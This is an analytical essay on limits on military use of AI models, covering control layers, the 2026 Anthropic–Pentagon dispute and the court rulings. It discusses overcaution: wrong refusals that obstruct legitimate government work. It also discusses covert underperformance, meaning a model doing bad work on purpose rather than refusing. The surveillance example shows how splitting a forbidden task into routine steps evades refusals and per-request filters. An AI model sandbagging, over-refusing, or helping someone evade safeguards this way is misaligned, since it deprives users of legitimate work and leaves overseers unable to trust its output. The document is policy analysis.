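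The companies' policies also differ on whether ranking buildings would be allowed. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" would have ruled it out before 2024, but its later policy could be read either way. Google's 2018 promise would probably have ruled it out too if the list was meant for choosing buildings to bomb. Meta's exception for American defence agencies would allow it. Anthropic's exception permits foreign intelligence analysis, which fits the task quite well, but its ban on the use of weapons might apply once the same list goes to a bomber crew as a strike plan.

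If the air force then bombs a clinic that the model ranked third, responsibility under the directive, where it applies, falls on the people who authorised and carried out the strike, who had to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Under Britain's approach, responsibility would extend further back, to the officer who accepted the risk and the people responsible for the data and the tests. A usage policy sets terms for the customer, but it does not make the company answerable for a wrong ranking in a use it allowed.

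All these rules require a person to be accountable for an attack, and several also restrict what a machine may do without human involvement. They are weakest on the exchange of information. The Pentagon's directive binds only organisations within the department, so the department would have to use the contract to require a company to disclose how often its model misranks buildings. Similarly, a usage policy does not oblige an air force to tell the company that it has begun using a summarising tool to choose targets.

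### Who should set the limits

Even before 2026, the case for letting developers restrict military use rested partly on their knowledge of their models. A company that has tested its model for months may know that the model invents details when a report is incomplete, or that small changes in wording alter its rankings, while an officer sees only a confident answer. If the company thinks the model is too unreliable to be used safely for a task, banning that use protects soldiers as well as civilians, much as a manufacturer protects pilots by limiting an engine's speed.

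Supporters can also point to weaknesses in the government's rules. An attack may be lawful even if it relies on poor evidence about a model's accuracy, because the test under the law of war is what the commander reasonably believed. The Pentagon can waive its senior reviews, and it does not publish their results. A supplier's refusal is one of the few checks that a department cannot remove by revising its own policy. A private company is also normally free to decide what it sells, as Google's employees insisted in 2018.

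The case for government control begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut a budget, and courts can punish war crimes, but the public doesn't elect the people who write a company's usage policy, and they can change it quickly. Google made its promise on weapons in 2018 and withdrew it less than seven years later, both times without a vote by anyone the technology might affect. The withdrawal is a problem for anyone who saw the 2018 promise as proof that companies can restrain governments.

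An armed force also needs to know in advance what its equipment will do. If a phrase such as "use of weapons" is open to interpretation, a commander may discover during an operation that the supplier reads it differently. The supplier usually can't see the secret intelligence that would justify an unusual request. Losing a tool at the wrong moment can get people killed, including the civilians the restriction was meant to protect. Defenders of government control can add that the directive, the legal reviews and the law of war would still apply even without the supplier's restrictions.

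Much of this disagreement depends on whether a limit reflects a fact about the model or a view about war. If tests show that a model picks the wrong building one time in ten, its developer deserves a hearing for the same reason the AEC did on radiation. An armed force might still accept the risk, but it should do so knowingly, and a named official should sign the decision. If the company objects to drone strikes however accurate the model is, it has no special expertise to offer, and the honest course is to refuse the contract or state the restriction clearly before anyone signs.

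A ban on fully autonomous weapons may come from a belief that today's models make too many mistakes, a belief that machines should never decide whom to kill, or both. Only the first reason weakens as models improve, so a company that gives only that reason should be ready to say what test result would change its mind.

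## How a limit on use is built into an AI model and who can change it

A company can write a ban on autonomous weapons into a contract, but the contract does not change the software. To enforce the ban through the software, the company's engineers must build the limit into the model or the system around it. Where they put it determines who can remove it later and who will notice if it fails.

A frontier model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Anyone who has the file and enough powerful computers can run the model. Most customers never receive the file. They use the model by sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. An armed force can't send secret material that way, so it needs a copy of the model on a network with no connection to the public internet.

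### Seven layers of control

A limit on use can be placed in any of seven layers. Contract terms, including the usage policy, state what the customer may do. Account access determines who can log in and lets whoever runs the service cut a customer off. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. Standing instructions are text that an application adds before every request, such as an order to answer only questions about vehicle maintenance. Separate filters, often smaller models, check each request and answer and can block them. Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, typically after the model has answered. Finally, the developer's staff may work alongside the customer and see how people use the model.

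| Layer | Who controls it | Does it work on an isolated network? | Who would notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Both parties, by agreement | Yes, but the developer can't check compliance | The user, who may have no reason to report it |
| Account access | Whoever runs the service | Yes, but the government decides who logs in | The network's administrators |
| Refusal training | The developer, before delivery | Yes, because it is part of the weights | Users notice wrong refusals, but perhaps not missing ones |
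| Standing instructions | Whoever builds the application, often a contractor | Yes, but the government or its contractor can rewrite them | Whoever tests the application |
| Separate filters | Whoever runs the computers | Only if the government installs them and leaves them on | Whoever reviews what they block and let through |
| Monitoring | Whoever holds the logs | Yes, but only the government need see the results | Whoever reads the logs |
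| Developer staff | The developer employs them; the government admits them | Only if they have security clearances and access | The staff, if they can see the work |

Refusal training is the only technical limit that automatically comes with the model file, but it is imprecise. Engineers train the model on examples because they can't write a rule into the weights as they would into ordinary software. The trained model may refuse a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one, or answer a forbidden request that is worded unusually. Standing instructions are much easier to edit, but also easy to remove.

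Account access is the least precise layer of control. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, and that the government lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic could not have disabled a copy on an isolated network in the same way.

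### One forbidden request in two settings

Suppose a contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans. An analyst asks the model to combine phone-location records, shopping data and social media posts into a daily list of everyone who attended a protest in an American city.

If the model runs in the developer's cloud, the contract forbids the request but does not stop it. The analyst has a valid account, so the login succeeds. The model may decline if the application's standing instructions restrict it to foreign intelligence, and refusal training may make it decline even if they don't. The analyst could avoid a refusal by splitting the job into small steps, such as matching phones to addresses, removing duplicates and sorting names by date. Each step looks like routine data work, so a filter that reads one request at a time would probably miss the purpose. Monitoring is more likely to detect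 it, because it can connect several hundred such requests over a week. The developer could then question the customer or suspend the account.

On an isolated network, the same contract applies, but the government issues the accounts and the developer can't suspend the analyst. The government or its contractor also writes the standing instructions and can delete the sentence about foreign intelligence. The model may still refuse the request if the analyst states it plainly, because the refusal training is part of the weights. If the analyst splits the job into steps, any filters and logs that could detect this belong to the government. They may expose an analyst acting without permission. But if senior officials ordered the list, those officials also control the logs, and the developer will probably never hear of it.

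OpenAI has tried to keep more of these layers under its own control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's newer name), the company describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, with security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". The agreement excludes copies "at the edge", or on equipment in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI also runs the safety systems around the model and retains "full discretion" over them.

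If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company can enforce a limit far better than a developer that hands over its model as a file, though much depends on what the cleared staff can see. The arrangement also poses a risk to the Pentagon, because a supplier with full discretion over its filters could add one during an operation. The Pentagon told a court that it feared this kind of interference from Anthropic, which appears to have had less technical control.

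### The sworn evidence on remote control

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, explained why in a memo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic could try to disable its model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden backdoors, and that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

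Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave a very different account in a sworn declaration. He said that once Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, the company can't read the Pentagon's requests, change the model or shut it down. The model is static, so it can't degrade or change by itself. Engineers can't patch it like ordinary software, so they have to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The government's version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

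Ramasamy works for a company that stood to gain from this evidence. But the government had access to the systems in question, and the court found that the government had not rebutted him. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, and said an audit was under way. When the court issued its order in August, the government had not claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

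The evidence that cleared Anthropic of remote interference also showed that its limits on use were weak. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) acknowledges that the company could influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". It could not enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems or see directly how people used the models there. Its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans therefore depended on the Pentagon's good faith and on whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into the models.

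#### The government's concern about new versions

By the July 30 hearing, the government was focusing on what Anthropic might do to its models before delivery. Parloff (2026) followed the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, said that an army can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification but can't do the same with a frontier model, so each new version might contain a limit Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that this was true of every frontier developer. He also argued that the government had changed its case only after learning that Anthropic could not control its models after delivery.

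Harlow's concern is technically sound, even though it doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Testers can easily find a common refusal, but a rare one may escape them. If a hidden limit affected one in every 1,000 requests of the kind the Pentagon makes, testers would need to try about 3,000 realistic requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A limit that applied only in an unusual situation, such as a conflict with one particular country, could go undetected in any number of tests that left out that situation. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it can keep using the old one while it tests the new one. This protects it from surprises but delays improvements. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that the Pentagon needs AI systems that work on the day of purchase and that it can modify and upgrade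 later.

A simple remedy would be to require the developer to list in writing every category of request it has trained the model to refuse, and to update the list with each version. The Pentagon would still have to trust the list, but testers would know where to look, and a developer that omitted a category would breach its contract. The list would also have legal value, since the D.C. Circuit held in September 2026 that training restrictions into a model can count as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

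### Government versions that refuse less

A developer can reduce refusals by training a separate version for government customers. The Pentagon has used one such version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to Anthropic, Claude Gov handles classified material better than the commercial model, which may refuse to work with such material. The difference is sensible, because a secret document held by a member of the public has probably been leaked, while intelligence analysts read such documents for their job. The Pentagon's usage policy for Claude was also looser than the commercial one, and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

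Other developers made similar concessions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), an official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop the guardrails for ordinary users in their Pentagon work. OpenAI, however, says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. Both statements can be true, because a developer can remove limits meant for the public and keep others.

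A version that refuses less will also refuse less when a disloyal employee or an intruder uses it, so controlling accounts and logs becomes more important. Such a version also needs its own tests, because months of public use may reveal a lot about the commercial model's mistakes but much less about a retrained version's, just as the Nimrod's long service showed little about the altered aircraft.

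### What refusals cost a military user

The government's lawyers took their main example of a harmful refusal from a civilian agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the district court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The incident is very weak evidence of sabotage, but it is fairly good evidence that a limit designed for the public can obstruct an agency doing legitimate work. A field hospital or a missile crew might not have time to wait for a fix.

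Unpredictable refusals can be worse than a fixed prohibition. A bomb-disposal unit will use something else if a model never gives advice on explosives. But if the model usually gives the advice and refuses only some wordings of the question, the unit may not discover the limit until it is working on a bomb.

Small refusal rates also add up when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task without a person directing every step. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one legitimate step in 200, and preparing a supply plan takes 40 steps. If the refusals are independent, the chance that at least one interrupts the plan is about 18 per cent:

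1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

A clerk who asks the same model three questions a day would meet a wrong refusal about once every two months.

#### Dependence on the supplier

When a model wrongly refuses a military user's request, the user often can't correct it. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to adapt the company's models, because the limits are built in through training. Even a cooperative supplier may be too slow, since a phone call would be of little use to a crew with seconds to respond to a missile. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations.

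Changing suppliers takes time too. On March 5, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. In July, Harlow said the work would finish by September 30. The lawsuits may account for some of the delay. Even so, the Pentagon planned to keep using the model for about half a year after calling it an unacceptable risk, which suggests either that the model was hard to replace or that officials were less worried than they said.

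#### Bad work without a refusal

A model trained to avoid certain tasks might do them badly without saying so, instead of refusing. An open refusal at least lets the user try another tool or give the job to a person. If a model quietly does a poor job of checking a convoy's route, an officer receives what looks like a finished report and may send the convoy.

A model might appear to comply with a task but do it badly, which complicates the case for training models to have ethical reservations about military work. A developer might reasonably want its model to decline an unlawful task, but nobody benefits if the model hides its refusal in poor work. An armed force could test for this by giving a model pairs of equally difficult tasks with different stated purposes and comparing the results. It would need to repeat the comparison for each new version.

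### Models whose weights anyone can download

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An armed force can download one without the developer's help and run it on any network it chooses. The developer can't close an account, read a log or withdraw the file. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it has no technical means of knowing whether a secret military unit complies.

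An open-weight model also comes with refusal training, but the developer has given up the power to change the model, and the user can train it further to weaken or remove the refusals. The user's ability to do this is the main technical difference from Claude Gov on an isolated network. Anthropic couldn't change Claude Gov after delivery, but Reuters' reporting suggests that the Pentagon couldn't easily change it either.

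This removes an armed force's fear that a supplier will interfere or withdraw. The force can also keep one version unchanged for years and test it as thoroughly as it likes. But it takes on work that a commercial supplier would otherwise do, including fixing wrong refusals and finding out why the model makes mistakes. In 1991 the Patriot project office knew which units to warn, but an AI developer may not know that an armed force is using its model, in which case it can't send a warning when it discovers a fault.

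Publishing the weights is also irreversible. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerously unreliable at identifying vehicles, it can release a better one, but old copies will keep running. An enemy can also download the weights and study the model's weaknesses before a war.

### Replaceable models and a decision layer the state owns

An armed force could keep using commercial models and still reduce its dependence on any one company. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state own the software that decides what a model's output may be used for. A model would analyse material and suggest options, but could not start an attack or any other serious action by itself. The state's software would choose which model receives each task, apply the state's own restrictions, keep the records and send important decisions to a person for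 approval.

In their account, a supplier can influence military decisions without giving orders or having bad intentions. It can build restrictions into the model, change its behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It may also be the only party that can explain why the model refused something. Over time, officers may stop asking for things the product doesn't do well.

The proposed remedy is to make models interchangeable. Every model would have to deliver its results in a common format, so the rest of the system would not depend on one company's product. The armed force would decide when to change versions and could return to an old one. It would also plan how to work with reduced capability when no suitable model is available. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.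 The Pentagon's months-long removal of Claude suggests that its systems would have done poorly on that test in early 2026.

The design would work best against withdrawal and unwanted updates, and less well against limits in the model's weights. The state's software could send a refused request to a second model, but this wouldn't help if that model refused it too. The software also couldn't detect covertly bad work unless it had something to compare the answer with. Running two models on every task would provide a comparison, but it would cost more, and both models might make the same mistake.

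Keeping several models ready has other drawbacks. The armed force has to test and secure each one and train people to use it. A common format may also leave out whatever one model does better than the rest. Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument without an experiment, and they withhold the internal methods of the system their design is based on, so outsiders can't judge how well the design would work under pressure.

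Disputes could still be less severe for both sides if models are easy to replace. An armed force that can switch models in a day has less reason to coerce a company that objects to a particular use, and the company can refuse with a clearer conscience if soldiers will not lose a tool they rely on.

A more serious objection is that the state would largely be checking itself. Wei and Shu want it to control refusals, records and final approval, so the organisation that wants to use the model would control nearly every layer. In the surveillance example, the officials who ordered the list of protesters could also remove the filter and decide who reads the logs. The director of naval reactors holds similarly concentrated authority, but over a hazard that threatens the Navy's own crews, whereas the officials who compile a surveillance list bear none of the harm to the outsiders on it. Giving an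 inspector outside the chain of command a copy of the logs would reduce this problem without giving the supplier a veto.

### The software around the model

All seven layers can work as intended and still miss a danger that arises from how a contractor has connected the model to other software. Riegler and colleagues argue that what an AI system can do depends on the model, the tools around it and how people use it, so restricting the model is necessary but not sufficient. They would make assessing a system the duty of whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In the systems they studied, this was the party that built the software around the model.

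Their evidence comes from computer security, but the argument applies well to military use. A model that ranks buildings for an analyst is safer if the software shows the evidence for each building and waits for a decision than if it hides the evidence and sends the top ten to an aircraft unless somebody objects within a minute. The weights and the refusal training may be identical in both systems. The developer would have no way to know which one the air force had built, but the contractor that wrote the software almost certainly would.

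The argument is less helpful when several parties share control. A developer trains the model, a contractor connects it to intelligence databases, and an air force decides how long analysts have to review each target. Each could blame another for the dangerous choice, as the organisations responsible for SL-1 did. Riegler and colleagues point out that existing regulation has no clear category for the builder of the surrounding software, so a contract would have to name one.

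On an isolated network, the contractor or military office that assembles the system is the natural choice to take responsibility for its safety, because it can see every component and test them together. It needs the developer's help, because only the developer knows what it trained the model to refuse and which failures it saw before delivery. Someone with the necessary clearance would therefore have to tell the developer, at least in general terms, what the system is for.

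## The 2026 dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together for more than a year before their dispute over a contract term. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it one of four large AI contracts. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not identify any supply-chain risk from the company until March 2026.

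### The negotiations

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth required a version of this clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

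From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who later wrote the memo on the company's risks. Amodei based much of his case on what Anthropic knew about its model. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

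Officials also became more suspicious because an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press accounts identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. It is unclear whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the legality of the operation, or something else. A developer has good reason to ask how people use its model, but an officer in the middle of an operation could easily take such a question as the start of a refusal.

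On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

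The district court later treated these threats as inconsistent, because the Pentagon described the company as essential in one and as a danger in the other. The threats are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon's real worry was that it depended on the company, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an armed force when it can't be replaced. But the Pentagon could have ended that dependence by accepting Amodei's offer to help with a transition.

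Amodei publicly refused the clause on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the Army could no longer use Claude to answer its customers' emails. Within days, agencies with no part in warfare, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, were cutting off Claude.

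### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. Congress had passed the older law, section 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Their definitions of risk look similar but differ in two important places:

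| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | A federal trial court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
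| Result | The court set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation on September 25, 2026 |

Under either law, the Secretary had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The assessment should come before the decision, as it should with the hazards of a weapon. But Michael dated his four-page memo on Anthropic's risks March 2, three days after Hegseth and Trump announced what they would do.

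On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said he thought the two sides were "very close here". Negotiators often keep talking after one side imposes a penalty, and the email supports the view that the dispute was mainly about a contract. But the email is hard to reconcile with the memo's warning that Claude might contain hidden backdoors, because signing a contract would not have removed a backdoor.

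#### One dispute in two courts

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. It could not bring all its claims in one court because the 2018 Act has its own route for appeals. According to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026), a company notified of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit.

The first rulings differed. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily barred the government from enforcing its ban on Claude. The government appealed a week later, according to a court brief by the Industry Trade Associations (2026). On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought the harm was mostly financial and did not want to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an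 active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

In practice, Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it in work for other customers.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin's final ruling, on August 27, covered Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. By then the government had backed away from its claim of remote interference and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

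Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The best evidence for this is Michael's memo, which lists the company's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had risen, although a newspaper interview doesn't change a model's weights. The government can reply that a supplier's public conduct helps predict how it will behave in a crisis, and any customer would be wary of a firm that took private negotiations to the newspapers. But officials were also speaking to the press at the time, and the memo gives no reason why Anthropic's statements made sabotage more likely.

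Lin also ruled that the designation did not fit section 3252, since nothing suggested that Anthropic would act like a hostile saboteur. Lin found that no statute let Hegseth bar defence contractors from all dealings with the company. The ruling also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before penalising it, and had not shown any urgency that would justify not doing so.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had never disputed. The ruling therefore did not give the company a right to sell Claude on its own terms. If Hegseth had only let the contract lapse and bought a different model, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

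### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 Act applies to any person who might manipulate how a product works. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Its main argument was that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because this training controls how Claude operates. Katsas accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions", but held that its motives were irrelevant under the statute.

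To explain why this endangered national security, the majority cited the dispute over the overseas operation and Claude's refusal of some requests from government users, although Anthropic had since resolved the problems with refusals. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

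This argument doesn't depend on the abandoned claim about remote control, because Anthropic trains its limits into the model before delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates. That is weaker support, since the Pentagon decides whether to install them.

The fear that a system will fail to engage is reasonable, but it applies to other companies' models too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas described it as unpredictable. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in insisting on a written right to forbid two uses.

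#### Whether a milder measure would have worked

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract in the ordinary way, without labelling the company a threat to national security. According to National Law Review, the majority thought an ordinary termination would have been just as damaging if the department had given the same reasons. The majority also doubted the harm Anthropic claimed, because the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

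The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. But the Pentagon assesses weapons hazard by hazard, and a model that summarises supply contracts is much less dangerous than one that helps to run a missile battery. Although reviewing every system could have taken months, the department had allowed six months for removing Claude. It could have reviewed the least dangerous uses during that time and perhaps kept some of them.

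#### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. One refers to an "adversary", and an AI company that openly restricts its product is not obviously one. The other, the 2018 Act, refers to "any person", which certainly includes such a company. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but said the 2018 Act didn't require one.

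However, the wording of the statutes can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Both considered the same negotiations and angry posts. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument from timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. When Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause.

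The timing is good evidence that the refusal triggered the government's response, but weaker evidence of why the response was so severe. Lin was judging a ban across the whole government and an attempt to make every defence contractor boycott Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. It is normal for a customer to stop buying from a firm that rejects its terms. It is harder to find a contractual reason to make a housing regulator stop using Claude, since the regulator did not need it for autonomous weapons. Both courts could therefore be right about the measures they were judging.

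The majority and Lin also disagreed about procedure. The majority thought the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Lin's view fits the facts better, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the designation, so she didn't need to consider the free-speech claim. She read "otherwise manipulate" in the context of the words before it. The list starts with sabotage and malicious functions, so in her view it concerns hostile conduct and its last item covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor whose terms the government dislikes must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

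The majority can reasonably answer that the list also includes extracting data, which a supplier can do without malice. It can also point out that Congress chose "any person" although an older law on the same subject used "an adversary". In reply, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

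A hypothetical case shows how the two readings differ. A company sells the Army a small drone with software that prevents it from flying within three miles of a civilian airport, and explains this limit in the manual. The Army later wants to patrol near an airport, and the company refuses to remove the limit. Under Henderson's reading, the Army can buy a different drone but can't call the company a supply-chain risk. The company could qualify as one under the majority's reading, because the limit controls how the drone operates.

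The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Those requirements may not be much of an obstacle, since the majority readily accepted both findings in Anthropic's case. *National Law Review* points out that the majority's definition could even cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The ruling therefore matters well beyond AI. Many developers build safety limits into their software, and a developer that knows it could lose all its defence business over a limit has a reason to leave that limit out.

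### What has happened since

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to practically every government contractor, and it repeated its complaints about procedure and retaliation. On November 18 the government opposed the request, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

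That position is hard to defend after a ruling that could affect so many suppliers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because, in three major cases since 2018, it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The court had not yet decided whether to take it when he wrote on November 20. Three cases are a small sample, though, and full-court rehearings are rare.

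Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's final ruling as well. It is unclear whether the government has appealed. It has less need to win that case while the other designation stands, because that designation alone is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

The Pentagon has not softened its view. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November 20 interview, given the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, in which Michael said the company was still a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battle-management software. Those complaints go well beyond the two bans the courts considered. According to *RedState*, Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have been thinking of the company's general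 policy, which is stricter and could apply to a defence manufacturer that buys the commercial version.

Contractors have to work out what the ban covers. The standard clause forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". That clearly stops an engineer from using Claude to design a missile part. It is less clear whether the same firm may use accounting software that includes Claude. Some firms may remove Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the question, which would bring the ban's effect closer to that of the boycott Lin ruled unlawful.

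### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May 1, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering the Pentagon's classified systems. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns.

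In a staff message that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He had just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival, so there is reason to treat his opinion with some caution. If OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement works as the company describes, it gives OpenAI more practical control over military use than Anthropic ever had.

This is awkward for the Pentagon's case, because the department excluded Anthropic, which had no access to its model after delivery, and accepted OpenAI, which says it can change its filters at will. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, those filters would also seem to manipulate how the product works. The important difference may be that OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and Anthropic didn't. That supports the majority's view that this was a contract dispute, but it makes "supply-chain risk" look like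 a poor description of the problem.

#### How much a clause can limit

Whether a contract really restricts the government depends on its exact wording. The four clauses below are invented, and all of them concern surveillance of Americans:

| Clause | What it adds to existing law | What happens if the law changes |
|---|---|---|
| "The department may use the model for all lawful purposes." | Nothing | The permitted uses change with it |
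| "The department will not use the model for unlawful surveillance." | No new ban, though the company might be able to claim a breach of contract | The permitted uses change with it |
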